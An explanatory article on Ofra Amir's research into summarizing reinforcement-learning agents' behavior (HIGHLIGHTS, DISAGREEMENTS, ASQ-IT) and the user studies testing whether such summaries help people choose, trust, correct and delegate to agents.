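# Ofra Amir on explaining agents: what summaries of behavior do for human trust and oversight

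## What Amir claims summaries of agent behavior can do

Ofra Amir is a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. She studies how people can understand autonomous agents, which are systems such as self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs that choose a series of actions in some environment. She joined the Technion in 2017 after a doctorate at Harvard. According to the university's *Ofra Amir* page, her research lies between artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, and her preferred applications are healthcare and education.

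Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward for doing well. Nobody writes down what such an agent should do in each situation, and the finished program is often a neural network whose numbers mean little to a reader. Amir's proposal is to show people how the agent behaves. A policy summary is a small set of demonstrations, typically short video clips, that conveys what the agent does across different situations. (Amir's early papers say "strategy" where later ones say "policy"; the meaning is the same.)

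### The problem and the claims

Ofra Amir, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and David Sarne of Bar-Ilan University posed the problem in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), a short paper for a conference track on speculative ideas, and expanded the argument in a journal article, *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019). They start from the observation that nobody can review what an agent does in every situation. A self-driving car reacts to speed, weather, road conditions and readings from several kinds of sensor, and even a very experienced driver will never have thought about many of the combinations, such as a tire exploding on a nearby car. People are also poor at simulating machines in their heads. Amir and her colleagues cite Donald Norman's 1983 finding that users' mental models, their working pictures of how a system behaves, are incomplete and unstable.

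Most explanation methods of the time did little about this, because they justified one decision after the agent had made it. Researchers call that a local explanation, while a global explanation conveys the agent's behavior as a whole. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation gives the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient. A global summary shows which treatments the agent would assign to patients in a range of conditions, and a clinician can study it before the agent has treated anyone. Amir and colleagues call the two approaches complementary and suggest combining them.

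Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, who turned the idea into an algorithm in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), object to having people watch the agent at length instead, because much of the footage would be dull (a car stuck in traffic for an hour) and viewers would give up or stop paying attention before anything informative happened. They compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts compile of a player's games, except that scouting videos tend to show only successes, while a summary of an agent should show its failures too.

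The position papers list three uses for summaries of agent behavior. Knowing an agent's behavior in advance can help people choose between interchangeable systems, such as rival voice assistants. It can also help them work with an agent, as when a surgeon knows the strengths and weaknesses of a surgical robot, and decide how much autonomy to grant it. The 2019 article adds the search for blind spots, which are situations that an agent handles badly without its users knowing. It suggests that an operator of search-and-rescue robots might use summaries to look for them.

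Much of this was conjecture, and Amir and her coauthors mostly say so. Amir and Amir "hypothesize" that summaries could help people choose between agents or set an agent's level of autonomy. The claim in both position papers that summaries improve people's mental models, and through them trust and collaboration, is also a hypothesis. The argument depends on summaries improving understanding and on better understanding improving decisions. Amir and her coauthors support the second step with earlier studies of robots and digital assistants, which did not test policy summaries. They support the first with their own Pacman experiments, in which participants picked the better of two agents more often after seeing HIGHLIGHTS clips, and by 2019 with some early work on predicting actions. They report no experiment in which summaries improved collaboration or decisions about autonomy.

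Amir and colleagues softened some of their claims between the 2018 and 2019 versions. For example, they first wrote that the new methods "will enable" parents and educators to choose better educational systems, then changed this to "have potential to". They did not change their forecast that legislators will understand autonomous vehicles better, perhaps shortening approval cycles.

The early papers sometimes treat more trust as a benefit in itself, although Amir and Amir also want people to know when an agent needs their attention, which may call for less trust. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020), which Amir co-wrote, uses the standard of "appropriate trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can really do. Achieving this match is usually called trust calibration. By this standard, a summary succeeds if it makes people wary of a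 bad agent.

### States, rewards and Q-values

HIGHLIGHTS relies on a few concepts from reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent is driving a car toward a highway exit. The state is the situation at one moment, including the car's lane and speed, its distance from the exit, and the surrounding traffic. In each state the agent has a set of possible actions, here taking the exit or driving on. After each action it receives a reward, a number the designer has based on the goal. For example, the car might lose one point for every minute on the road. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

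A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. If taking the exit leaves ten minutes of driving, that action has a Q-value of −10. If driving on means turning back at the next exit and arriving after 25 minutes, its Q-value is −25. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where s is the state, a the action, r₁, r₂ and so on the successive rewards, and E the expected value, since traffic is partly chance. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put it to their study participants without symbols: Pacman tries to predict its future total score and takes the action with the highest prediction. These are learned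 predictions, and they can be wrong.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The 2019 article outlines three families of methods for deciding which states belong in a summary. In the first, a designer uses a rule of thumb for what makes a state interesting. In the second, an algorithm searches for the demonstrations from which a learner could best reconstruct the whole policy. In the third, people program their own agents for the same task, and the summary draws on the situations they treat as distinct in their code, on the theory that those are the ones people care about.

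HIGHLIGHTS belongs to the rule-of-thumb family. Its measure of the importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst available action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

with the maximum and minimum taken over all actions a. Missing the highway exit costs 15 minutes, so that state scores 15. A choice between two city streets that lead home in ten and eleven minutes scores 1. The idea is older than the algorithm. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces state importance to a 1996 dissertation by Jeffery Clouse, and researchers had since used the measure to decide when a teacher agent should spend its limited advice on a student agent.

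The algorithm takes the agent's policy and a fixed budget of clips, because a viewer's time and attention are limited. In the Pacman experiments the budget was five clips of 40 consecutive states each, drawn from 50 simulated runs. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the agent in the simulator, keeping the last 40 states and actions in memory.
2. At every step, compute the importance of the current state from the agent's Q-values.
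3. If the summary still has room, add the state. If it is full, add the state only if it beats the least important one already there, and throw that one out.
4. Let the agent play on for ten more states, then save the 40 in memory as the clip. The viewer sees the lead-up, the important moment and what came of it.
5. Consider no new state until 50 steps after the last addition, so that clips do not overlap.

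The surrounding trajectory matters because a viewer may not understand a single action out of context, such as one second of a car driving. Because of the 50-step pause, if a fairly important state enters the summary and a far more important one follows 20 steps later, the algorithm skips the later state, and the saved clip ends before reaching it.

Choosing scenes by importance alone can fill a summary with near-duplicates. Suppose a three-clip summary holds two narrow escapes from ghosts, with importance scores of 50 and 45, and one scene of Pacman eating a power pellet, with a score of 20. If a third ghost escape turns up with a score of 40, basic HIGHLIGHTS drops the pellet scene to make room for it. Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state in the summary. The third escape scores lower than the escape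 it is compared with, so the pellet scene stays. The variant needs a measure of distance between states, which is easy to define when each state is a list of numbers. Huber and colleagues later rebuilt it to work from recordings. Their version sorts 10,000 recorded states by importance, goes down the list, and skips any state too close to one already chosen.

### Two admitted weaknesses

In a state with three actions whose Q-values are 10, 9.5 and 9, the importance is 1, which is appropriately low because the choice makes little difference. In a state with values of 10, 8 and −40, the importance is 50, but it falls to 2 if the third action is removed. If no sensible agent would take that action, the high score reflects a disaster that would not happen. Amir and Amir concede this and note that the measure may make no sense where many actions are available, because agents will never consider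 the worst one.

How much this matters depends on the environment. A viewer may well want to see an agent walk safely past a cliff. But a car at speed can always swerve into the barrier, so nearly every state in that setting has a terrible action available, and the measure no longer helps distinguish between states.

Huber and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from a simple Pacman with four actions to the Atari version with nine, and found that best-minus-worst "did not generalize well". Some of the nine actions overlap ("left" and "up-left" often do the same thing), and two of the three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action has little basis for its Q-value, which can end up arbitrarily low. The team switched to the gap between the best and second-best actions, which gives 0.5 and 2 for the two states above. Septon and colleagues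 then kept the original formula for a highway simulation with five actions and used the newer one for Pacman. But the newer formula gives an I(s) close to zero whenever two good actions are interchangeable, even if every other action is fatal. Researchers therefore have to fit the definition of importance to each environment by hand.

The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that importance comes from the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir warn that a low-quality agent may not recognize the states that people would consider important. For example, a car that has never learned that pedestrians matter might have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 at a crossing with a child on it. The importance would be 0.2, so the summary would leave out the crossing. This weakens the hope that summaries will expose blind spots, because a blind spot can keep the scene that would reveal it out of the summary.

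Amir and Amir suggest replacing the simple gap between Q-values with their variance or with regret, the loss from taking an action other than the best. Variance does not obviously help, because the −40 in the example would dominate it too. To address poor judgment, they suggest pooling the importance scores of several agents, which should work as long as the agents do not all misjudge the same situations. They also want summaries to convey how likely each situation is, so that viewers do not read too much into one vivid event. They suspect that scenes in which two agents act differently would help people compare them better. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, later built and tested such summaries.

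Another proposal was to score whole trajectories, which Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), working independently of Amir, do in *Know your Trajectory*. They multiply best-minus-worst, which they call the "classic" measure, by a term for how close the agent is to its goal, and average the result over a run. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs under the classic measure earned an average reward of 117 and took the full 1,000 steps, while the five under the new measure earned 207 in 319 steps. The new measure is clearly better for finding good runs in a mixed set, but less clearly better for summaries, because a score that rewards closeness to the goal favors successes, much as a scouting video does, and the study had no human viewers.

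In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) describe limits that have less to do with the formula. They write that people can watch only so many demonstrations and must find the patterns in them unaided. They instead turn a log of the agent's behavior into text and have a large language model write the summary. The position papers had already allowed summaries to be textual or visual.

### How to test a summary

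The 2018 position paper covers measures of success in a few lines, while the 2019 article lists them. Some of the listed measures need no human participants: how long a summary takes to compute, and how well a learning algorithm can recover the agent's policy or reward from it. Five of the measures that involve people closely match Amir's claims.

| Measure | How a study can apply it | What it bears on |
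|---|---|---|
| Predicting actions | Ask what the agent would do in situations the summary did not show | Whether people understand the policy |
| Predicting performance | Ask which of several agents would do better, or where an agent would fail | Choosing an agent, spotting blind spots |
| Collaboration | Score a person and an agent on a simulated joint task | Working with an agent |
| Confidence against accuracy | Ask how sure people are, then check whether the sure ones are right | Trust calibration |
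| Mental effort | Give a standard workload questionnaire after viewing | What the summary costs its viewer |

Predictions and joint performance are objective measures of what people get right or achieve, while confidence and effort are subjective measures based on what people report about themselves. Amir and colleagues stress the importance of comparing the two kinds. The first Pacman experiments support this, since people's confidence did not always match their accuracy.

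The list has no separate test of delegation, meaning whether people let the agent act when it would do better than they would and step in when it would not. Yet one of the original claims was that summaries help people decide how much autonomy to grant. Someone can rank two agents correctly and still give control to the better one in a situation that neither can handle.

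## Choosing between agents and deciding whether to rely on one

Choosing between two agents is the most basic use Amir proposes for summaries, and the first her group tested. It is easy to score, because researchers can train agents whose skill they know and count how often people pick the better one. The choice is harder when both agents are competent, because they can look much alike, than when one is an expert and the other has barely learned the game. People who have just corrected an agent also tend to expect that it has improved.

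### A novice and an expert

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Mrs. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and runs from ghosts until a power pellet makes the ghosts edible. The weakest agent trained for 200 games and averaged 2,262 points, the middle one trained for 400 and averaged 2,732, and the best trained for 2,000 and averaged 3,826. Forty people recruited online watched clips of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. Each person compared all three pairs of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of play, which represented what someone would see if they watched an agent until their time ran out.

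The odds of choosing correctly were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening moments, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. Someone who would be right half the time with the opening moments would be right about 92% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, and someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time. For the random-clip comparison, Amir and Amir print a p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the summaries made no difference) of 0.001, but their test statistic implies about 0.008, so the odds ratio is the safer number to rely on. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the middle agent with the best. Amir and Amir think the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and the best were easy to tell apart even with random clips.

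Clips of the opening moments misled people most on that easy pair. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on and that viewers read this as recklessness; one wrote that its "risky turns" would make it die before its opponent. The clips never showed the agent's strength, which was escaping the ghosts, reaching a power pellet and then eating them for 200 points each. Watching an agent for a while can give people the wrong idea of it, and this is a stronger argument for summaries than the boredom of long footage.

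A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that avoids near-duplicate scenes. It helped most on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with basic HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir found no significant difference between the versions on the other two pairs. Both versions beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for the basic version and 5.15 for the diverse one. People who explained their choice on the hardest pair often cited a clip from the diverse summary of the weakest agent, in which the ghosts caught Pacman.

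Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and their confidence did not track their accuracy. In the first experiment, they were better at telling the best agent from the middle one with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. For the other two pairs, the published account is inconsistent about which clips made people more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips without changing confidence. Amir and Amir guess that viewers do not know what a short summary has left out, so a poor summary can feel as complete as a good one. If that is right, people cannot use their confidence to judge whether they have seen enough.

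When asked directly, people rated HIGHLIGHTS summaries as more helpful than the alternatives, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. Amir and Amir offer two explanations. A weak agent has few skills to display, so its summaries all look similar. Its Q-values are also less accurate, which may lead the algorithm to pick worse clips.

### Two competent agents

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately. Amitai and Amir point out that two good agents will often rate the same states, such as a narrow escape, as most important and take the same correct action there. Their summaries then look alike even if the agents behave differently in much of the rest of the game. If the summaries show different scenes, the agents are still hard to compare because the viewer cannot see what the other agent would have done in each scene.

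Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which the two agents would act differently. One agent, the Leader, plays the game, and at every step the program also computes the action that the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. When the actions differ, the Disagreer plays on from that state for a few steps (five in one game, ten in another), and the program records where it ends up. The program then rewinds the game to the point of disagreement, and the Leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game come up.

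This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm has to rank them. The agents' opinions at the moment of the choice are a poor guide. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, each agent rating the other's move as bad, and a few seconds later both cars are in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore compare the states in which the two agents end up:

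importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|,

where s_L and s_D are the last states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach, and V is the sum of both agents' valuations of a state, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the Leader ends in a state that the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer in one that they value at 0.3 and 0.4. The importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. For the overtaking cars it is close to 0. The summary shows the five highest-ranked disagreements, minus near-repeats, with both agents on the screen together.

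Amitai and Amir tested this on Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river on floating logs. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points. Another averaged 55,000 because it was bad at detecting oncoming cars, and a third, with half the training, averaged 50,000. Seventy-four people compared the agents in pairs, some using HIGHLIGHTS summaries and the rest using disagreement summaries. The disagreement group picked the better agent more often in all three pairings (p < 0.0001 for both pairs that included the expert, and p = 0.018 for the two weaker agents).

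The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled to identify the expert even though it scored twice as much as its rivals. Judging by their comments, many participants thought the expert was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to one clip in which the frog hops between logs. A single memorable event misled people here, whereas one had helped them choose correctly in the Pacman experiment. Despite the large difference in accuracy, the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or satisfaction.

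A second study, with 45 people, used simulated highway driving. The agents had different priorities, such as speed or distance from other cars, and participants had to say which agent showed each trait more strongly. Disagreement summaries were significantly better in only one of the two pairings (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute most of that advantage to luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane, where a different agent had learned to drive. They conclude that disagreement summaries are at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying differences in style, which is a much weaker result than the one for Frogger.

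The Frogger study also leaves open why disagreement summaries helped. People with disagreement summaries saw both agents in the same situation on one screen, while people with HIGHLIGHTS watched two separate videos. Perhaps showing any scene side by side would have helped nearly as much. The method also has a limit that better experiments would not remove. If two agents make the same mistake, they do not disagree about it, so the summary does not show it. Disagreement summaries are therefore useful for choosing between agents but poor for deciding whether either is good enough.

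### Whether an update helped

People who use an agent may also have to judge whether a new version is better than the old one. They may have a stake in the answer if the new version came from their own feedback. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this case in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Their design also helps settle the question left open by Frogger, because three of their four groups saw the two policies side by side, and those three differed only in how the scenes were chosen.

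The agent moved around a grid, collecting colored balls and trying to avoid lava on its way to a goal. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every move. Participants learned the scoring and played three practice games themselves. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent play a board and corrected any action they disagreed with. Solomon and colleagues had trained six policies in advance, each with different priorities. An "update" swapped in the related policy that agreed best with the corrections so far, rather than training the agent on them. Participants could then keep the new policy or go back to the old one. They had been warned in the instructions that an update might make the agent worse.

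After exclusions, 280 people remained. The 73 in the "salient-contrast" group saw demonstrations of the old and new policies on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The table compares this group with the other three.

| Comparison group | People | What they saw after an update | Salient-contrast group better at judging updates | Salient-contrast group delegated more (one-sided test) |
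|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A text notice, with no choice to make | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.078 |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board just corrected | p = 0.003 | p = 0.068 |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on one of 18 boards, picked at random | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.02 |

A correct judgment means choosing the policy with the higher average score across all 18 boards. The control group had no choice, so its result reflects accepting every update, 65% of which helped. The advantage over the random-board group shows that the choice of scene matters, since both groups saw the policies side by side on boards that the experimenters had picked.

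The two groups differed most when an update made the agent worse or no better. In those cases, 72.7% of judgments in the salient-contrast group were correct, against 42.0% in the same-board group. People in the same-board group, who watched a replay of the board they had just corrected, accepted more than half of these updates. The groups were much closer on good updates.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to a habit of assuming that feedback helps. That is probably one cause, but the replay can also mislead an unbiased viewer. Suppose an update makes the agent favor blue balls more but avoid lava less. On a board with no lava in the way, the viewer sees only the improvement. This seems to have happened fairly often. In the control group, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board, but only 65% helped on average across boards. So at least 9 in every 100 updates helped on the corrected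 board but not on average, and these make up about a quarter of the 35 in 100 that did not help on average. The same-board group was the best at saying whether the agent had improved on that particular board, which the replay could show them.

They were also about as satisfied with their explanations. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 4.98 for the same-board group, 4.90 for salient contrast and 4.61 for random boards, and the differences were not significant. The same-board group gave significantly higher ratings than the salient-contrast group (5.06 against 4.55) on one item, which asked whether the demonstrations helped people see how their feedback had changed the agent. A designer who relied on user ratings would have had some reason to choose the same-board replay and none to choose the display that helped people catch the most bad updates.

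Solomon and colleagues found the salient-contrast board by computing what each policy would score on each board under the true scoring rule and taking the board with the widest gap. Anyone who has that rule can run both policies on all 18 boards and see which is better without a human judge. Human judgment is most useful when nobody has managed to write the preferences down, but then the board can't be chosen this way. One could instead rank scenes by the agents' own valuations, as DISAGREEMENTS does, but an agent's misjudgments would then affect the choice of scene again. Solomon and colleagues did not test that version, though they concede that their way of selecting demonstrations may not carry over to other environments. The 72.7% is best read as what people can do when the right scene has already been found for them.

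### Handing over control

At the end of the study, participants chose whether to rely on their final agent. Their bonus depended on the score in one more game, which they could play themselves or let the agent play. The salient-contrast group let the agent play most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant (p = 0.02). The p-values against the other two groups were 0.068 and 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for a difference only in the predicted direction, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Solomon and colleagues report no correction for making three comparisons, and the simplest correction would raise the p-value of 0.02 to 0.06.

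Even a clear rise in delegation would not show that people's trust had become better calibrated. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which people decide whether to delegate by weighing their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. They may therefore hand over control because they overrate the agent or underrate themselves. Participants in the gridworld study mostly thought they were better players than the agent. On a scale where 4 meant "same", the salient-contrast group rated the agent at 3.64 on average, and the same-board and control groups rated it at 3.13 and 3.09. If these ratings were accurate, many of the people who delegated should have kept control.

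Better evidence comes from which participants delegated. In the salient-contrast group, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who did not (p = 0.006), and the other groups showed no such gap. The salient-contrast group also had better agents overall, averaging 9.77 points against 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for control. The gap in delegation suggests that people in the salient-contrast group relied more on better agents. But a significant gap in one group and none in the others does not establish that the groups differ from each other, and attentive people may have been better both at choosing updates and at knowing what they had chosen. Solomon and colleagues also compare the delegated agents with other people's agents, not with the skill of the people who had to decide.

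An earlier experiment at Berkeley found a similar split between what people say about trust and what they do. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people a driving program's behavior in "critical states", where the best action is much better than the average one. This criterion is closely related to the HIGHLIGHTS measure. Sixty participants judged two programs, one of which had trained for longer and could handle some simple traffic situations the other could not. Seeing critical states, rather than a minute of driving or a set of random states, had only a weak effect on whether people said they trusted the better program more (p = 0.1). But when asked how likely they were to take the wheel at particular moments, the critical-states group was significantly more willing to take over from the worse program than from the better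 one (p = 0.001), and the other groups were not. The critical-states group was also less inclined to take over from either program. Its trust both increased and became more discriminating, but counting how often people delegate would have shown only the increase.

Amir's group has since built summaries specifically for such takeovers. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, gave a simulated car a deliberate fault. In the leftmost of four lanes, it could only accelerate, or only brake. They scored possible summaries by training a simple model on each one and checking how well it predicted the car's actions elsewhere. Among 160 participants, those who saw a high-scoring summary were better at spotting where to intervene than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). However, each question showed two paused scenes and required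 people to take over in one of them, so the study didn't test whether they would step in at all. In a pilot, participants who saw a crash in the summary tended to match that summary to any agent that crashed, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes.

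## Predicting what an agent will do and finding its faults

A summary covers a few states, and the viewer has to guess what the agent does in all the others. A rough impression may be enough to choose between two agents. But to predict one agent's next action, the viewer needs some method of generalizing from the clips to a new situation, and a summary that suits one method may not suit another.

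### How people fill in the gaps

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), a joint project of Amir's group and Doshi-Velez's, compared two ways of predicting an agent's actions from a summary. The first is to find the most similar state in the summary and assume the agent will act the same way again, which is called imitation learning when a machine does it. The second is to infer the agent's goal from its behavior and then work out which action would serve that goal. The machine version is inverse reinforcement learning, so called because it works back from behavior to rewards. Suppose a summary shows an agent stepping left onto a blue tile. Someone using the first method expects it to step left from similar spots, while someone using the second expects it to head for blue tiles, even if the nearest one is on the right.

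A program can use either method as a model of the viewer and pick the clips accordingly. Lage and colleagues look for the summary T, made up of k states with the agent's action in each, that maximizes

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where π* is the agent's policy, M is the model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy such a viewer would reconstruct from the summary, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. For a copying viewer, the program adds one example at a time, always the one that most reduces wrong predictions elsewhere. For a goal-inferring viewer, it picks short runs of behavior that rule out goals under which the agent would have acted differently.

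Lage and colleagues first tested the idea with programs in place of people. The programs generally reconstructed the policy best from a summary made for their own method, in tests using a small Pacman maze, a simulator of HIV treatment and a gridworld where each tile color carried its own reward. In a companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues report that some summaries worked tolerably for both methods in Pacman and the HIV simulator, but none did in the gridworld.

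They then recruited 147 people online. Each saw one summary, for either the gridworld or the HIV simulator, and predicted the agent's action in nine further states with the summary still on the screen. The HIV agent read six blood markers (under made-up names) and decided whether to give each of two drugs. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Environment and summary | Copying program | Goal-inferring program | People | Random guessing |
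|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| HIV, made for goal inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Gridworld, made for copying | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld, made for goal inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the HIV simulator, people did significantly better with the summary made for copying (p < 0.001). When asked how they had decided, 78% of them described copying and only one person described inferring a goal. The advantage was about one more correct answer in nine, which is probably larger than a designer would usually see, because Lage and colleagues picked summaries and test states on which a mismatch made the programs do much worse.

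In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no difference. When people described their reasoning, 27% said they inferred a goal, 15% said they copied, and the rest were too vague to classify. The 20 people who inferred a goal got 66% right and the 11 who copied got 27%, though these groups are small. The goal-inferring group did equally well with either summary, so their reasoning seems to have mattered more than which summary they saw. Some viewers relied on cues that neither program used. One thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile color.

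*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that predicting an agent's next action is easy to test but may have little practical use. It treats identifying the agent's overall goal as a separate test. In later studies, Amir also asks mostly about goals and priorities.

### Adding explanations of single decisions

Clips show what an agent does but not why, so a local explanation of each decision might help viewers generalize. Huber and colleagues tried this with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. They divided 133 people into four groups, who saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips from random moments, with or without the map as a green overlay.

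The clips came from three Pacman agents. One had trained on the ordinary score, one on rewards for power pills alone, and one on the ordinary score with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants named up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. In a second task, they chose the better player from each pair of agents.

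| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

The choice of clips strongly affected results in the first task, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). In the second task it made a significant difference only without maps (p = 0.014). The maps did not significantly improve any result. Their effect came closest to significance when people chose between agents after seeing random clips (p = 0.062) and when people who had seen HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described the strategies in words (p = 0.088).

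People's written answers suggest that the maps conveyed some information. Viewers who had them more often noticed that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pacman, while viewers of the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips more often identified the agents' goals. But fewer than a third of the reasons people gave mentioned the green overlay, and in pilot studies some people mistook widely scattered highlighting for a sign of a thorough agent, when the agent had not yet learned where to look. The maps also hardly depended on which action the agent was considering, so they could not explain why it went left rather than right.

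Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the sources of the expected reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c runs over the kinds of reward. A car might value moving right at 10, with 7 coming from driving in the right-hand lane, 2 from changing lanes and 1 from speed. Viewers see these parts as bars beside the scene. The numbers are the ones the agent uses to choose its actions, whereas a saliency map is an analysis that someone runs after training. The price is that designers have to build the split into the agent before it trains.

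The study tested four agents in a highway environment, with 127 participants after screening, and three agents in Pacman, with 159. Participants were again in four groups, which saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without the bars. For each pair of rewards, such as those for speed and for driving in the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent.

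The bars improved accuracy in both environments (p < 0.02 for each comparison on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random ones only in Pacman (p = 0.002), and adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars brought no significant overall gain, though it may have helped people compare rewards of similar size. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and 55% of people with both aids ranked the two correctly, against 44% with bars and random states. Without the bars, 26% did so with HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% with random clips, no better than guessing among three answers. People with the bars were more accurate than people with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone, but no more confident or satisfied.

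This success for local explanations is less general than it looks. The bars displayed the quantities that participants were asked about, and Septon and colleagues concede that the method may have suited the task too well. They also suspect that the highway allowed too little variety in behavior for the choice of scenes to matter. They did not test whether the bars would help someone predict the car's next move.

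An independent study also supports using demonstrations. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Pacman agents to pursue four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible, and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action and 22.5% with a saliency map. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People's accuracy was unrelated to how easy they found an explanation or how well they thought they understood it. The videos were not HIGHLIGHTS summaries, so the result supports showing people an agent's behavior but not any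 particular way of choosing scenes.

The evidence that summaries help people predict an agent's actions is therefore partly indirect. Well-chosen scenes helped people work out an agent's priorities in two studies using Pacman, but not in the highway environment. Lage and colleagues did ask participants to predict actions, but they did not test HIGHLIGHTS, and participants got most of the answers wrong with every summary.

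### Asking for a clip

In all of these studies, an algorithm selected what people saw. Someone who suspects a particular fault may want to see the agent in a particular situation, which a fixed summary may not include. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a system that lets users ask to see the situations they are interested in. An extended version of the paper, also titled *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), describes the system and its two user studies in more detail.

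The system works from recordings of the agent and doesn't need its Q-values, so the agent's misjudgments cannot prevent the user from seeing a scene. But the user has to think of the right situation to ask about, the recordings have to contain it, and the system has to have a term for it.

Finding the right terms took several attempts. In pilot studies people wrote requests in their own words, and many were too vague to search for, such as "The Frog can jump longer." Amitai and colleagues next tried a template language and finally settled on drop-down menus, which offer 30,000 possible queries for the highway environment. A query goes through these steps:

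1. The user wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car, get clear of it at some point, and finish in lane 4.
2. In the menus, the user sets the start to "lane 1" and "behind", the end to "lane 4", and adds the constraint that "behind" changes along the way.
3. The system translates this into a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time: lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4. Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "eventually" and G means "always from here on". The first two terms describe the opening frame. F ¬behind requires some frame with no car ahead, and F G lane-4 requires the clip to end in lane 4.
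4. A program has already labeled every recorded frame with the terms that are true of it, using the cars' coordinates. Suppose five successive frames carry the labels "lane 1, behind", "lane 1, behind", "lane 2", "lane 3" and "lane 4".
5. The system reads the labels forward until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, here the fifth. It then reads backward to find where that clip starts, here the second frame, and cuts out frames two to five.
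6. It carries on through the recordings in the same way and shows the user up to four of the matching clips, with more on request.

The search itself takes about 0.2 seconds. After watching, the user can narrow the query, for instance by requiring the car to stay behind another vehicle throughout.

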